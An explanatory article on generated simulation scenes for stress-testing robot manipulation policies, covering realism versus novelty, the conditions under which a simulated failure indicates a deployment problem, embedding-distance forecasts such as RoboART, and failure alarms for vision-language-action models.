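# Realism versus novelty in generated test scenes for robots

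## Generated test scenes for robots, and when a failure in one matters

A generated test scene is an arrangement of objects, lighting and cameras that software produces to test the program controlling a robot. Most are simulated. Researchers generate hundreds of them to find out where a robot fails before it is used in a home or factory. But the program also fails in many scenes that no robot will ever encounter, so someone has to decide which failures matter.

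### Policies, scenes and success rates

A robot arm might be fixed to a table, with a cup and a plate in front of it and a camera pointing at both, when someone types "put the cup on the plate". The robot's policy is the program that turns the camera images and the instruction into movements. Engineers usually record people steering a robot through tasks, sometimes thousands of times, and train a neural network to reproduce the recorded movements, rather than writing the policy's rules by hand.

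A policy repeatedly takes in a new picture and outputs a short burst of movement. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes one set-up in which the network predicts ten small movements at a time, the arm carries out the first eight, and the cycle starts again 0.4 seconds later. Each movement consists of seven numbers that specify how to shift and turn the hand and whether to open or close the gripper.

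Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Developers take a model trained on images and text from the internet and train it further on robot demonstrations, so a network that already links the word "cup" to pictures of cups learns to output movements too. A VLA takes instructions in ordinary words, and the same network can attempt many tasks. But VLAs are still fragile and can fail after a minor change that leaves the task unchanged. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* that even large collections of robot demonstrations cover only a small part of the possible object positions, lighting, camera angles and layouts.

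A simulator computes how objects move and collide, and renders the images the robot's cameras would take. The policy receives these images in place of real ones, and its output drives a simulated arm. The test scene is everything around the policy: the objects and their positions, the lighting, the cameras and the surroundings. A test scene can also be physical, such as a table with a cup on it.

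Each trial ends in success or failure according to a rule that the testers fix beforehand, for instance that the cup stands on the plate and the gripper has let go. The same policy can succeed in a scene and then fail in it a minute later, because many policies use random numbers when they compute a movement. Testers therefore repeat the trial and report the success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completes the task. Zhao and colleagues work with its complement, the failure rate:

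P_fail(θ) = E[1 − success]

Here θ is the list of numbers that describes the scene, "success" is 1 or 0 for each trial, and E is the average over trials. In practice the average is crude because Zhao and colleagues run four trials per scene, so the measured rate can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. A policy with a true success rate of 25% will fail all four trials about 32% of the time (0.75⁴), and will then look as if it could never do the task.

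### Why software generates the scenes

Testing on a real robot is slow because somebody has to put the objects back after every trial, watch the arm, and rearrange the room for each new condition. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, needed more than 500 physical trials to measure two policies under twelve altered conditions. Some tests can also endanger the robot, its surroundings and people, as the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind (2025) warns in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. To find out whether a robot will leave broken glass on the floor or put plastic on a stove, for example, a tester has to set out the glass or heat the stove.

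Guessing which changes to a scene will make a robot fail doesn't work well either. Majumdar and colleagues describe a policy trained on more than 3,000 pick-and-place demonstrations. Changing the table height by a few centimetres cut its success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing closer than anyone had in training made almost no difference. One might have expected the opposite, since the demonstrations had objects in many places but nobody standing that close.

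Fixed benchmarks, or standard sets of simulated tasks, miss much of this. Yang, Dagli and colleagues observe in *RoboLab* that users of the popular benchmark LIBERO often train and test in nearly identical environments, so scores soon approach the maximum and stop being informative. Zhao and colleagues took three VLAs that scored about 96% to 98% on one group of LIBERO tasks and searched for altered versions of the same tasks. They found hundreds of scenes in which the VLAs failed at least some of the time. π0.5, the best of the three on the standard tasks, succeeded in 98.4% of trials on those tasks and 38.0% on a set of scenes from the search. The 38.0% is not an estimate of π0.5's general reliability, because the search kept only scenes in which the policy had already failed at least once.

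Red teaming means deliberately searching for conditions that make a system fail or act unsafely. The term comes from the military, where a team plays the enemy to find the weak points of a plan. Developers of language models adopted it, and in 2025 Majumdar and colleagues still described red teaming in robotics as nascent.

One of the three main ways to generate scenes for red teaming is to have an optimiser vary the settings of a simulator. Zhao and colleagues describe a tabletop scene with 25 numbers (object positions, camera position and angle, lamp position, colours), run the policy in a batch of eight scenes, and let the optimiser shift the next batch towards settings that made the policy fail. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) applies a similar search to the shapes of objects, deforming them slightly until a robot can no longer grasp or insert them.

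Language models can write the scene and the task. In RoboLab, a prompt such as "messy counter" yields a list of objects and a layout. *ReGen* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) works backwards from a behaviour. Given "turning on the faucet", its language model generates situations that would call for it, such as rinsing a dish or watering a plant, and a program then builds the scene.

Image and video models start from a picture from a real robot's camera. Majumdar and colleagues use an image model to make edits such as "add a person close to the table" and estimate from the edited pictures how far the policy's performance would fall. The Gemini Robotics Team uses the edited picture as the first frame of a video. A video model then generates what the cameras would show as the arm moves, and the policy responds to those frames as if they were real.

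### Scenes that are too strange and scenes that are too familiar

A search for failures has a simple goal, which *SPHINX* (2026), a work on self-driving cars, states as a formula. Leaving out the symbol for the policy, which stays fixed during the search, it reads:

ξ* ∈ arg max L(ξ), for ξ in Ξ

The goal is to find, among all permitted scenarios Ξ, a scenario ξ* for which the loss L is largest, where a larger loss means worse behaviour by the policy. The difficulty comes from Ξ, which in driving is restricted by physics, the meaning of traffic signals and the limits of the simulator. *SPHINX* stresses that the search has to stay inside this structured, realistic space.

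Without such limits, a search could put the cup two metres from the arm, switch off every light, or turn the camera to the wall. The policy would then fail every time, giving the scene the highest possible score, a failure rate of 100%. An engineer could learn something from a scene in which the cup's handle points in an awkward direction and the arm drops the cup in seven trials out of ten, but that scene scores only 70%. A search rewarded only for failure would therefore select the cup at two metres instead.

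Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, had met the same problem when generating training environments for software agents. An adversary rewarded for making the agent do badly produced worst cases that were "often unsolvable". They instead had the adversary work with a second agent and rewarded it by the second agent's score minus the first's, so it gets no reward for an environment that defeats both agents equally.

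Zhao and colleagues found scenes in which a policy always failed even without a search. In a side experiment, they drew scenes evenly from the whole permitted range of their 25 settings, with a budget of 3,200 trials, or about 800 scenes at four trials each. They then counted the scenes in which a policy sometimes failed and sometimes succeeded. There were none for the VLA π0-FAST, which failed consistently, 29 on average for OpenVLA-OFT, and about 179 for π0.5. The scenes came from the same range for all three policies, so π0.5 sometimes succeeded in more than a fifth of the kind of scene in which π0-FAST always failed. A failure rate of 100% may therefore mean that the task is impossible, or only that the policy is weak. In their main search, Zhao and colleagues leave out every scene in which the policy fails all its trials.

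Some generators can produce a "failure" that corresponds to no actual scene. In *RoboMD*, Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024) search a space in which each point is a list of 512 numbers representing a hypothetical change to the robot's surroundings. They note that some points correspond to nothing physically plausible.

Staying close to scenes that are known to be fine helps keep test scenes realistic, but it may reveal few failures. When Zhao and colleagues drew scenes from a narrow spread around the benchmark's standard settings, the scenes resembled one another and brought out few failures in the two stronger VLAs. A scene in which a cup has moved one centimetre under the same lamp is realistic, but the policy almost certainly copes with it, so the tester learns very little. A range wide enough to contain unknown failures will usually contain impossible scenes too. The problem is harder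 because "realistic" can mean that a picture looks right, that physics allows the scene, or that such scenes are common.

### From a generated failure to a deployment problem

Suppose a generator has produced a scene in which the policy fails, and an engineer wants to conclude that robots in use have a problem. The conclusion follows if three premises hold:

1. Possibility: the scene could exist, and the robot could complete the task in it.
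2. Recurrence: the policy also fails in the real version of the scene.
3. Exposure: robots in use will meet scenes like it, often enough to matter given the harm.

We can try them out on a case from Zhang and colleagues. In a simulator, they moved a cup along one axis of the table and ran the same policy ten times at each position. The policy succeeded every time with the cup 20 centimetres from its original place and failed every time at 24 centimetres. They were looking for abrupt changes of this kind, so the case gives little evidence of how a typical four-centimetre shift affects a policy. Suppose the task is the same as before, to put the cup on the plate.

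A test is possible if the scene could exist and the robot could complete the task in it. This scene meets the first condition, since a cup can stand four centimetres further along a table. A scene where the cup hovers above the table or overlaps with the plate would not. The second condition is harder to check. The policy may fail at 24 centimetres because its training contained no cups there or because the arm cannot reach that far, and a success rate of 0% is consistent with both explanations. One success by a person steering the same arm by remote control, or by a better policy, would show that the arm can do the task.

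*LIBERO-MAX* (2026) ran 8,000 altered cases through automated checks on the simulator's state, which verified that objects were stable, supported and visible and that no new unrelated contact had appeared. The paper states that passing these checks does not establish that a scene looks natural to people or that a robot can still complete the task after every alteration.

To test whether a simulated failure recurs, someone puts a real cup at the matching spot on a real table and runs the policy again. The result may differ because the simulated cup's weight and surface may not match the real cup's, and the simulated picture never quite matches the camera's. For example, the real gripper might catch a rim that the simulated one missed. Even when both runs fail, they can fail for different reasons. Zhang and colleagues show a robot that was supposed to put a cloth in a basket but dropped the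 cloth, while in a generated video of the same task the robot grasped the basket instead. An engineer who relied on the video would try to correct the robot's choice of target, when the problem was its grip.

Exposure depends on where robots work, so testing the policy can't reveal it. No scene repeats exactly, so any claim about exposure has to cover scenes similar to the failing one, and the result depends heavily on how broadly that class is defined. A scene with this exact cup, plate and lamp angle will never recur, but one with a cup past a certain line on the table could come up every day in a household.

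Whether a failure matters also depends on how much harm it does. For household robots that suffer crashes or hardware faults, *Failing Gracefully* (Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) proposes weighing the probability that the robot hits something against the severity of the result. The same reasoning applies to a policy that fails at its task. If the arm misses a cup and the owner is mildly annoyed, the failure has to be frequent before it matters much. But if the arm tips a cup of boiling water over a child, the failure matters even when the scene is rare.

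The premises come apart easily. A table lit by a flashing purple lamp is possible, and the policy may well fail there in reality too, but outside a nightclub few robots will ever work under one. A cup just out of the arm's reach is a common sight in kitchens and fails on possibility, because no policy could bring that arm to it. (The owner may still have bought the wrong robot.)

An absurd scene can still be useful. If a policy moves to the spot where the cup usually stood in training, instead of to the cup, a scene that nobody would ever set up might reveal this behavior most clearly. That is a good reason to look at such scenes, and perhaps to train on them. But to show a problem in deployment, the engineer has to find the same behavior in an ordinary scene, and the three premises then apply to that scene.

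## What makes a scene realistic, and what makes it new to the robot

### Five meanings of "realistic"

An engineer who calls a generated test scene realistic may mean any of five things:

- Physically possible: the objects could be where they are, and during the trial they move as real objects would.
- Task still doable: this robot could complete the task in this scene.
- Sensibly arranged: the objects are in places where people would normally put them.
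- Convincing to the camera: the images look like those the robot's real cameras would take.
- Frequent in the world: robots in use often come across scenes of this kind.

A scene can be realistic in one of these senses and unrealistic in another. A mug floating five centimetres above a table breaks the laws of physics, but a simulated arm can still grasp it. A mug on the top shelf of a cupboard is where it belongs, but a small arm on the worktop can't reach it. A frying pan on a pillow is physically possible, an arm could lift it, and a photograph of it would look real, but hardly anyone keeps a pan there. A sock on a kitchen counter is also out of place, but it isn't unusual in a home with children. A table set with fish knives for twelve guests is sensible but rare. A simulator with crude graphics can show an ordinary kitchen that doesn't look like a photograph.

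A simulator can get the physics of an everyday scene wrong, even though whatever happens often in the world must be physically possible. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a policy called LingBot-VA that put a can into a basket in the simulated benchmark RoboTwin and let go of it. The physics engine, the part of the simulator that computes contacts, wrongly detected an overlap between the can and the basket's thin wall. It pushed the two apart within a single time step of four milliseconds, the can shot out at 22 metres per second, and RoboTwin recorded a failure.

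LingBot-VA failed 44 times on five tasks with thin-walled containers, and Zhou and colleagues found ejections of this kind in 40 of those failures. An ejection doesn't always make the policy fail. It also happened in 19 successful trials, and a can may fall back into the basket. After Zhou and colleagues corrected the fault in the engine and ran new trials, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100, compared with 89 before. The fault would not have shown up in a picture of the can above the basket or in a check of the starting layout, so a check for physical possibility has to cover the whole trial.

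Checking whether a task is doable raises a similar problem. RoboTwin runs a scripted demonstration in each scene and scores the policy only where the script succeeds. On the can-and-basket task, the script failed in 22 scenes. Zhou and colleagues found an ejection in 16 of them, and the script succeeded on replay in 13 once they limited how fast the engine could push objects apart. RoboTwin had therefore rejected at least 13 scenes in which the robot could do the task. So a failed demonstration, like a policy's failure, doesn't prove that a task is impossible.

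Sometimes only the camera image goes wrong. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) ran the VLA OpenVLA on five simulated tasks, with and without a black rectangle covering part of each camera image. They kept the simulated objects, the physics and the rule for success the same. OpenVLA succeeded in 57 of 100 trials with clean images and in 17 of 100 with the rectangle, so changing the image alone lowered its success rate by 40 percentage points. On a real robot, a hand or a smear on the lens could hide as much of the view, but neither looks like a clean black rectangle, so this result doesn't show whether OpenVLA would do as badly with a smeared lens.

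These meanings of realism bear on different premises of the argument that a failure in a generated scene indicates a problem in deployment. The possibility premise requires a physically possible scene and a doable task. A convincing picture matters for the recurrence premise, because a policy that fails on an artificial-looking image may cope with the real one. The exposure premise is mostly about how often such scenes occur in the world. Sensible arrangement has no premise of its own and is only a rough clue to frequency, since people tend to put things where they belong but also leave socks on counters. A generator that removes every untidy scene for the sake of realism would remove much of what a household robot sees.

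### Novelty to people and novelty for the policy

"New" is ambiguous too. A scene is new to people if it differs from what they have seen or would expect, which they can judge by looking. Its novelty to the policy is how far it lies from the policy's training data, measured in the policy's internal representation. A neural network turns the camera image into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and its later parts compute the movement from the embedding instead of the image. Two images with nearly the same embedding will therefore lead to nearly the same movements, however different they look to us. A change that a person barely notices can also move the embedding a long way.

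The robot that Majumdar and colleagues red-teamed shows how different realism and novelty can be. All its demonstrations took place under fixed lighting on the same pink mat, with blocks, plush toys, small cans and artificial fruit. Most people would find that scene slightly odd and a real apple on a wooden table very ordinary. But the policy was trained on thousands of episodes on the pink mat and none on a wooden table, so the table is the unfamiliar scene.

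In the trials, the policy's performance was ruined by a small change in table height that a visitor to the laboratory might not notice. The person standing close to the table, whom a visitor would see first, made almost no difference. One of the two policies in the study was also fairly robust to a large trash can at the edge of the mat, which any visitor would have noticed.

Much of the apparent conflict between realism and novelty comes from confusing scenes that look strange with scenes that are new to the policy. Searching for strange-looking scenes leads away from sensible and frequent ones, so each gain in novelty reduces realism almost by definition. Scenes that are new to the policy can still be realistic. A table of a different height is physically possible, sensibly arranged and common, since tables and worktops vary in height between homes, yet it was the hardest condition for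 the robot.

Confusing how odd a scene looks with how new it is to the robot leads to two mistakes. A tester who ranks scenes by how odd they look will spend all their time on coloured lamps and never change the table. A tester who sees an ordinary-looking scene may assume that the policy was trained on something similar, although only the training data can show whether it was.

### Estimating failure from distance

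Majumdar and colleagues used edited pictures to predict a policy's performance, based on how new the pictures are to the policy. They presented this method, RoboART (robotics automated red teaming), at the Conference on Robot Learning in September 2025.

RoboART starts from pictures that the robot's overhead and wrist cameras took at the beginning of ordinary episodes, which the researchers had kept out of the training data. Imagen 3, an image model, edits the pictures, for example by turning the pink mat blue or putting a candle on it. It edits each camera's picture separately, and a vision-language model discards poor edits. RoboART uses 100 edited observations for each change.

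The policy then processes each edited observation as far as its embedding, and the arm doesn't move. RoboART compares this embedding with those of ordinary observations from the training data and finds the nearest one:

s(o) = min over i of [ 1 − φ(o)·φ(oᵢ) / (‖φ(o)‖ ‖φ(oᵢ)‖) ]

Here o is the edited observation, the oᵢ are the ordinary ones, and φ is the policy's embedding. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two embedding vectors. If they point in the same direction, the cosine is 1 and the distance is 0, and if they are at right angles, the distance is 1. In the experiments, Majumdar and colleagues average the distances to the five or ten nearest neighbours instead of using only the smallest, so that a single chance match has less effect.

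A distance of, say, 0.2 means nothing by itself, so RoboART needs a threshold above which an observation counts as an anomaly. It sets the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a sample of ordinary cases to limit how often a new ordinary case raises an alarm. Suppose there are n ordinary observations that the policy didn't see in training, and let R be the policy's success rate in ordinary conditions. RoboART computes the distance of each, sorts the distances from small to large and picks one of them:

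τ = the ⌈(n + 1)R⌉-th smallest distance

The brackets mean rounding up. Majumdar and colleagues used 70 observations in one of their checks. With that many observations and a success rate of 65%, (70 + 1) × 0.65 is 46.15, so the threshold τ is the 47th smallest distance, and 23 observations lie above it. If a new ordinary observation comes from the same source as these 70, the probability that its distance exceeds τ is at most 35%.

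An alarm that goes off in up to a third of ordinary scenes would be useless as a warning. RoboART needs it for a different purpose. The policy fails in about 35% of ordinary trials, and the threshold makes the share of anomalies in ordinary scenes match that figure. The forecast for any changed condition is then

predicted success = 1 − α

where α is the share of edited observations with a distance above τ. If 90 of the 100 pictures edited to show a different table height exceeded the threshold, RoboART would predict a success rate of 10%.

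Conformal prediction only guarantees a limit on how many ordinary observations count as anomalies. It doesn't show that the policy fails on the anomalies, or that anomalies and failures increase together when the lighting changes. Majumdar and colleagues call the link between anomalies and failures their primary hypothesis, and only trials on the robot could test it.

### What the trials found

The robot had to grasp an object that the operator marked on the overhead image. Majumdar and colleagues trained two policies on the same demonstrations, which a motion planner had generated. Both are diffusion policies rather than VLAs. They start from random numbers and refine them step by step into a movement. One, the hybrid policy, can also choose a single position for the hand and have a conventional planner find the path there. Its embedding has 512 numbers, and the plain diffusion policy's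 has about 264,000. Each policy succeeded in about 65% of 30 trials under ordinary conditions.

The researchers then tried both policies under twelve changed conditions: red, green or blue light; a red, green or blue mat; one of four added objects (a black trash can, a white one, a laptop or a candle); a person near the table; and a different table height. They ran each policy at least 20 times on the real robot in each condition.

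To see whether RoboART had put the conditions in the right order, they used Spearman's rank correlation. Rank the twelve conditions by measured success and again by predicted success. For each condition, take the difference d between its two ranks. If there are no ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

with n = 12. Two identical rankings give 1, exactly opposite ones give −1, and unrelated ones give a value near 0. The result was 0.8 for the hybrid policy and 0.7 for the plain diffusion policy. For twelve conditions, 0.8 is what one would get if each condition stood a little over two places from its true rank. RoboART was therefore good at separating the worst conditions from the harmless ones and less reliable about the order in between.

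Ranks ignore how large the differences are, so Majumdar and colleagues also report the average gap between predicted and measured success rates, which was 10 percentage points for the hybrid policy and 19 for the plain one. They describe both gaps as roughly within the noise of a success rate measured in 20 trials. This is fair for the smaller gap, because the rate measured in 20 trials is off by about 9 points on average when the true rate is 50%, and by less when it is near 0 or 100%. The larger gap is about twice that 9-point error. Some of the excess may come from the starting figure of 65%, which is based on only 30 trials, but some of it probably reflects wrong predictions.

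The forecasts also depend on the user's choices, such as how many neighbours to average and how many ordinary observations to compare with. For the hybrid policy, the rank correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.79 across the combinations that Majumdar and colleagues tried. For the plain policy, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, although most values were above 0.5. The main results use some of the better settings. RoboART is meant to avoid trials under changed conditions, so someone who applies it to a new policy has no such trials to help choose the settings and should probably expect somewhat worse forecasts.

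Still, the main pattern fits the idea that novelty depends on the policy. RoboART correctly predicted that added objects and people would have little effect on the hybrid policy, that new colours and light would hurt it moderately, and that the new table height would hurt it most. It also correctly predicted that blue light and the table height would hurt the plain policy more than the hybrid one. Both policies had learned from the same demonstrations and were tested in the same scenes, so a single ranking of scenes by strangeness could not have produced both predictions.

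### Using the forecasts to choose training data

Majumdar and colleagues also used the forecasts to decide what new training data to collect. They took the three conditions in which the hybrid policy was predicted to do worst (blue light, the changed table height and the blue mat) and collected roughly 100 demonstrations in each, which took about an hour per condition. They then trained the policy further on 80% old and 20% new data. Its success rate in the three conditions rose by a factor of 2 to 7. It also rose by a factor of 2 to 5 under other colours of light and mat, for which they had collected no new data, and improved somewhat in ordinary conditions.

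Improvement factors like these are only possible from a low starting success rate. A policy that succeeds in 10% of trials can improve sevenfold, but one that succeeds in 65% can't even double its success rate. The experiment also has no comparison policy trained in conditions chosen some other way, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from RoboART's choice of conditions and how much from 300 extra demonstrations in varied conditions. It does show that the robot could do the task at the new table height, because the planner demonstrated it there and the retrained policy then did much better. The failures at that height therefore meet the possibility premise, and they also meet the recurrence premise because they happened on a real robot.

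A later study co-authored by Majumdar, *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (Zha, Badithela and colleagues, 2025), supplies some of the missing comparisons. It examines which kind of variation (lighting, camera position, table height and so on) a developer with a limited budget should record more of. The method trains several policies on different amounts of data for each kind of variation and extrapolates how quickly performance improves. One version measures performance by running the policies. Another, which takes less work, replaces the success rate with the similarity between embeddings of the training scenes and of the scenes where the robot will work, using the same nearest-neighbour cosine as RoboART.

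Zha and colleagues tested the version that uses embedding similarity on three simulated tasks with two budgets each, and compared it with three simpler strategies, such as recording equal amounts of everything. It beat all three in five of the six cases, although in two of these it led the next-best strategy by less than one percentage point. In the sixth case, a task that involved pulling a cube with a tool, recording equal amounts did better (78.5% against 73.4%). They also tested it on a real robot with the VLA π0. Embedding similarity picked the same kind of data as real trials did for two tasks, folding a towel and putting a mouse in a drawer. They call the evidence preliminary, and note that curves from real success rates remain slightly better predictors. Embedding similarity is still a useful guide to which data to collect, which is easier than predicting how often a robot will fail.

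### Where the forecasts can go wrong

RoboART's forecasts depend on edited pictures, which are not always realistic. When the image model turns the light blue, it recolours the picture but leaves the shadows unchanged, whereas changing a real lamp would alter them too. When it adds an object, it edits the overhead and wrist pictures independently, so the two can show a trash can of different shapes or in different places. Each picture may be convincing on its own, but no single object could produce both views.

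To imitate a different table height, the researchers enlarged the part of the picture that shows the table, after the image model had recoloured the mat. Enlarging a picture makes objects bigger, but it doesn't reveal sides of them that a nearer camera would see, and part of the measured distance may come from the new colour. RoboART's most striking prediction was correct, although it relied on one of the cruder edits.

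To find out how much the edits matter, Majumdar and colleagues ran the same distance measure on real pictures from the start of the trials. For the hybrid policy, the predictions were worse with real pictures than with edited ones. The rank correlation fell from 0.8 to 0.6 and the average error rose from 0.10 to 0.20. For the plain policy, the correlation was 0.8 and the error 0.21, close to the results with edited pictures. There were only about 20 real pictures per condition, against 100 edited ones, so chance may explain much of the difference. For the plain policy, the threshold was also so strict that most real pictures from the changed conditions counted as anomalies, and the researchers loosened it by assuming a success rate of 80% in ordinary conditions instead of the measured 65%. Better image editing alone would therefore probably not make the forecasts exact, because part of the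 error comes from treating distance as a stand-in for failure.

Some changes are not visible in the image. If somebody fills an opaque bottle with sand, the image and the distance stay the same, so RoboART predicts no change in performance, even though the gripper may drop the heavier bottle. Majumdar and colleagues give an object's mass as their example, and a slippery coating or a stiff drawer would be just as invisible. They suggest testing such changes in a simulator, which can vary mass directly but also differs from reality. RoboART also uses only the first moment of an episode, so it cannot detect an unfamiliar situation that arises later, such as a toy rolling away when the gripper touches it.

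Finally, RoboART's developers wrote the list of twelve conditions with common weaknesses of such policies in mind, and RoboART only ranked them. If nobody had thought of the table height, the policy's worst weakness would have stayed hidden. Majumdar and colleagues propose repeating the process, each time adding conditions similar to those with the worst forecasts, but this still explores only conditions close to those somebody has already thought of. The list is also a poor guide to how often a robot would meet each condition. Six of the twelve are red, green or blue light or a mat in one of these colours, and the instructions for the light specify an "extremely intense" hue. Few homes are lit like that, and a robot is much more likely to meet a table of a different height.

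### Does distance predict failure in VLAs?

In 2026, several research groups tested whether signals inside a VLA, some of them distances from the training data, can warn of failure while the robot is working. This is harder than RoboART's task because a warning has to be right about a particular trial. RoboART needs only the right share of anomalies across 100 pictures, so its mistakes on single pictures can cancel out.

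*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an embedding lies from the average of the training data and gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training data hardly vary. If the training embeddings always have a value near 3 in one position and range from −50 to 50 in another, a value of 10 is very unusual in the first position but normal in the second. The method needs no examples of failure, which is useful because failed runs can be scarce, expensive or unsafe to collect (*VLAConf*, 2026).

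Seligmann and colleagues tested the distance alarm with two VLAs on six real tasks, with about 80 runs of each policy per task. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if the alarm separates failures from successes perfectly. The scores ran from 0.78 to 1.00 for X-VLA, the smaller model, and from 0.58 to 0.95 for π0.5. These ranges are hard to compare directly, since a random alarm also scores higher when a policy fails more often, but two alarms can be compared on the same runs. Seligmann and colleagues built a second alarm that ignores novelty and checks whether the policy's planned movements agree with those it planned a moment ago. With π0.5, on a task in a kitchen setting, this alarm scored 0.99 and the distance 0.62. On a task with a drawer, the distance did slightly better, at 0.69 against 0.62.

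The distance was better at catching policies that kept repeating the same attempt or fell back on a default movement, and it often gave its warning earlier. But some failures escape both alarms, such as when a policy stops halfway or ignores the instruction. In such cases the scene may be entirely familiar and the movement smooth. Seligmann and colleagues also stress that an unfamiliar state need not lead to failure. Mahato and Ren write that, for robots in general, an unusual view may be harmless and a familiar one may precede a failure.

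Until someone repeats the experiment, their own data are only weak evidence that colour doesn't matter. OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 trials with clean camera images but in none of 100 when they rescaled the images' colours, and it is hard to see why distorted colours would prevent every failure.

Distance works much less well on new tasks than on familiar ones. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,180 runs of two VLAs and compared several kinds of alarm. Unlike RoboART, their distance-based alarms use failed runs as well as successful ones. A moment gets a high score if its embedding is closer to moments from failed runs than to moments from successful ones. They rated each alarm from 0 to 100 by how many failures it caught before they happened, across different false-alarm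 rates. A random alarm would get about 20 or less. The table compares the Mahalanobis distance with VLA-TuG, a small neural network they trained to recognise the moments before a failure.

| Setting | Mahalanobis distance, familiar tasks | Mahalanobis distance, new tasks | VLA-TuG, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 85.7 | 40.2 | 47.9 |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T | 70.7 | 29.2 | 47.4 |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks with known skills | 69.6 | 30.6 | 40.2 |
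| LIBERO-X, new combinations | 64.4 | 22.3 | 47.0 |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 71.2 | 15.9 | 39.0 |
| Real robot | 43.0 | 19.6 | 25.8 |

On familiar tasks the distance is a good alarm, and in the top row it beats VLA-TuG, which scored 75.1 there. On new tasks it loses more than half its score in every setting, and for entirely new skills it does no better than chance. VLA-TuG also declines, but by less. The distance probably does worse on new tasks because even successful runs are far from the training data, so it no longer separates them from failures. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) similarly argues that detectors of this type memorise the training tasks, and that detectors trained on labelled examples transfer poorly from one kind of disturbance to another. Training on altered scenes may partly fix the transfer problem, since *SAFECAST* (2026) reports that training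 and calibrating an alarm on deliberately altered scenes can make it more robust.

These results are compatible with RoboART, whose forecasts concern the average over a condition and a single familiar task, grasping, but they limit how a tester can use it. For a VLA meant to handle hundreds of tasks, a large distance may only mean that the instruction is new. The tester would have to compare scenes within one task and check on the robot whether the most distant ones are the hardest. Scenes close to the training data also need some trials, because a policy can ignore its instruction even on the table where it was trained.

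Measured novelty also depends on which part of the network supplies the embedding. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), on humanoid robots for shops, sorts the robot's states into familiar, somewhat unfamiliar and very unfamiliar, using distances in the part of the VLA that encodes the state of the robot's own body. This can detect an elbow at an angle the training data never covered, and the tool lists the joints responsible. But it would give the same result in an empty shop and a crowded one if the robot stood in the same posture. Majumdar and colleagues used an embedding that combines the pictures, the arm's position and the instruction, so a change in any of these can change their distance.

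This is also why a generator can't simply look for the scenes farthest from the training data. An image of random noise would probably be farther away than any kitchen, and so would the trash can that has one shape in the overhead picture and another in the wrist picture. A large distance can mean either a real scene that the policy has never encountered or a picture that no camera could take, so someone has to rule out the impossible pictures separately.

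## Rules and limits that keep searched scenes plausible

A search for failures looks through the permitted scenes, each described by a list of numbers θ, for the one in which the policy does worst. Defining which scenes are permitted is usually harder than writing the search. Nobody can specify the set of all plausible scenes for a computer, so each system uses an approximation, which can include impossible scenes and exclude real ones. The impossible scenes are easier to notice because somebody eventually looks at them, while the excluded ones never appear in the search results.

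### Lists written by people

The simplest limit is a fixed list of allowed changes. In one version of RoboMD, Sagar and colleagues take this list from past failures or expert knowledge. A program trained by reinforcement learning then applies the changes one after another until the robot's policy fails. For example, it might turn the table black, set the light to 50%, and then change the table's size. The program is rewarded when the policy fails and penalized when it succeeds, so it learns to pick changes that break the policy.

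After training, the program has a score f for each change a on the list and turns the scores into shares:

share of a = exp(f(a)) / Σ exp(f(a′))

The sum covers the whole list. If three changes have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their shares are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Sagar and colleagues interpret the shares as a map of failure likelihoods, but the shares always add up to 100%, so they can only rank the changes. A policy that failed constantly under all three changes could get the same shares as one that rarely failed under any.

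A list of variations makes plausibility easy to check, because a person has approved every entry. Combinations also need checking, since two entries may conflict, such as a red table and a black table. RoboMD uses 21 variations in one comparison, which gives 210 pairs, few enough for someone to read through. However, the search can't find anything outside the list. RoboART has the same limit with its twelve conditions.

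RoboMD's main version gives up the list and searches the space of 512 numbers in which some points correspond to no physical scene. Sagar and colleagues don't forbid those points. They make them less rewarding. RoboMD first learns from a set of trials that somebody actually ran, with known outcomes. When the search proposes a new point, RoboMD looks up the nearest of these trials and assumes that the proposal would end the same way. For a failure, the reward is

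K / (d + 1) − 5n

Here K is a constant, d grows with the distance from the known trials, and n counts how often the search has just repeated the same choice. The reward for a failure is the full K right next to a known trial and a quarter of K at d = 3. The search therefore tends to stay near scenes that someone has set up, but it can leave them. On four simulated tasks, RoboMD's predictions for 21 variations that were not in its training were 61% to 80% accurate, so letting the search go beyond known scenes makes it somewhat less reliable.

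### Smooth changes of shape

A list is too coarse for object shapes, because a screwdriver's handle can be thicker, flatter or more tapered by any amount. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (GRT) represents an object as a mesh, a surface made of small triangles. It marks some triangle corners as anchor points, which must stay fixed, and others as handle points, which the search may move. The values in θ are the displacements of the handle points, with three numbers for each point.

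Moving a single corner by five millimetres would produce a spike that no factory makes. GRT avoids spikes by giving each triangle a 3 × 3 matrix that describes how the triangle should stretch and turn. It then looks for the positions V of all the corners that fit these matrices best:

V* = arg min ‖LV − ∇ᵀAJ‖² + λ‖KV − T‖²

J contains all the matrices, and L, ∇ and A are fixed quantities computed from the original mesh. The first term is small when the surface stretches and turns as the matrices specify. In the second term, K selects the anchor points and T contains their original positions, so the term is small when the anchors haven't moved. The number λ sets the weight of the second term. GRT then gradually adjusts the matrices until the handle points reach their targets. Neighbouring triangles share corners, so moving a handle point also moves the surface around it, producing a bulge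 or a taper.

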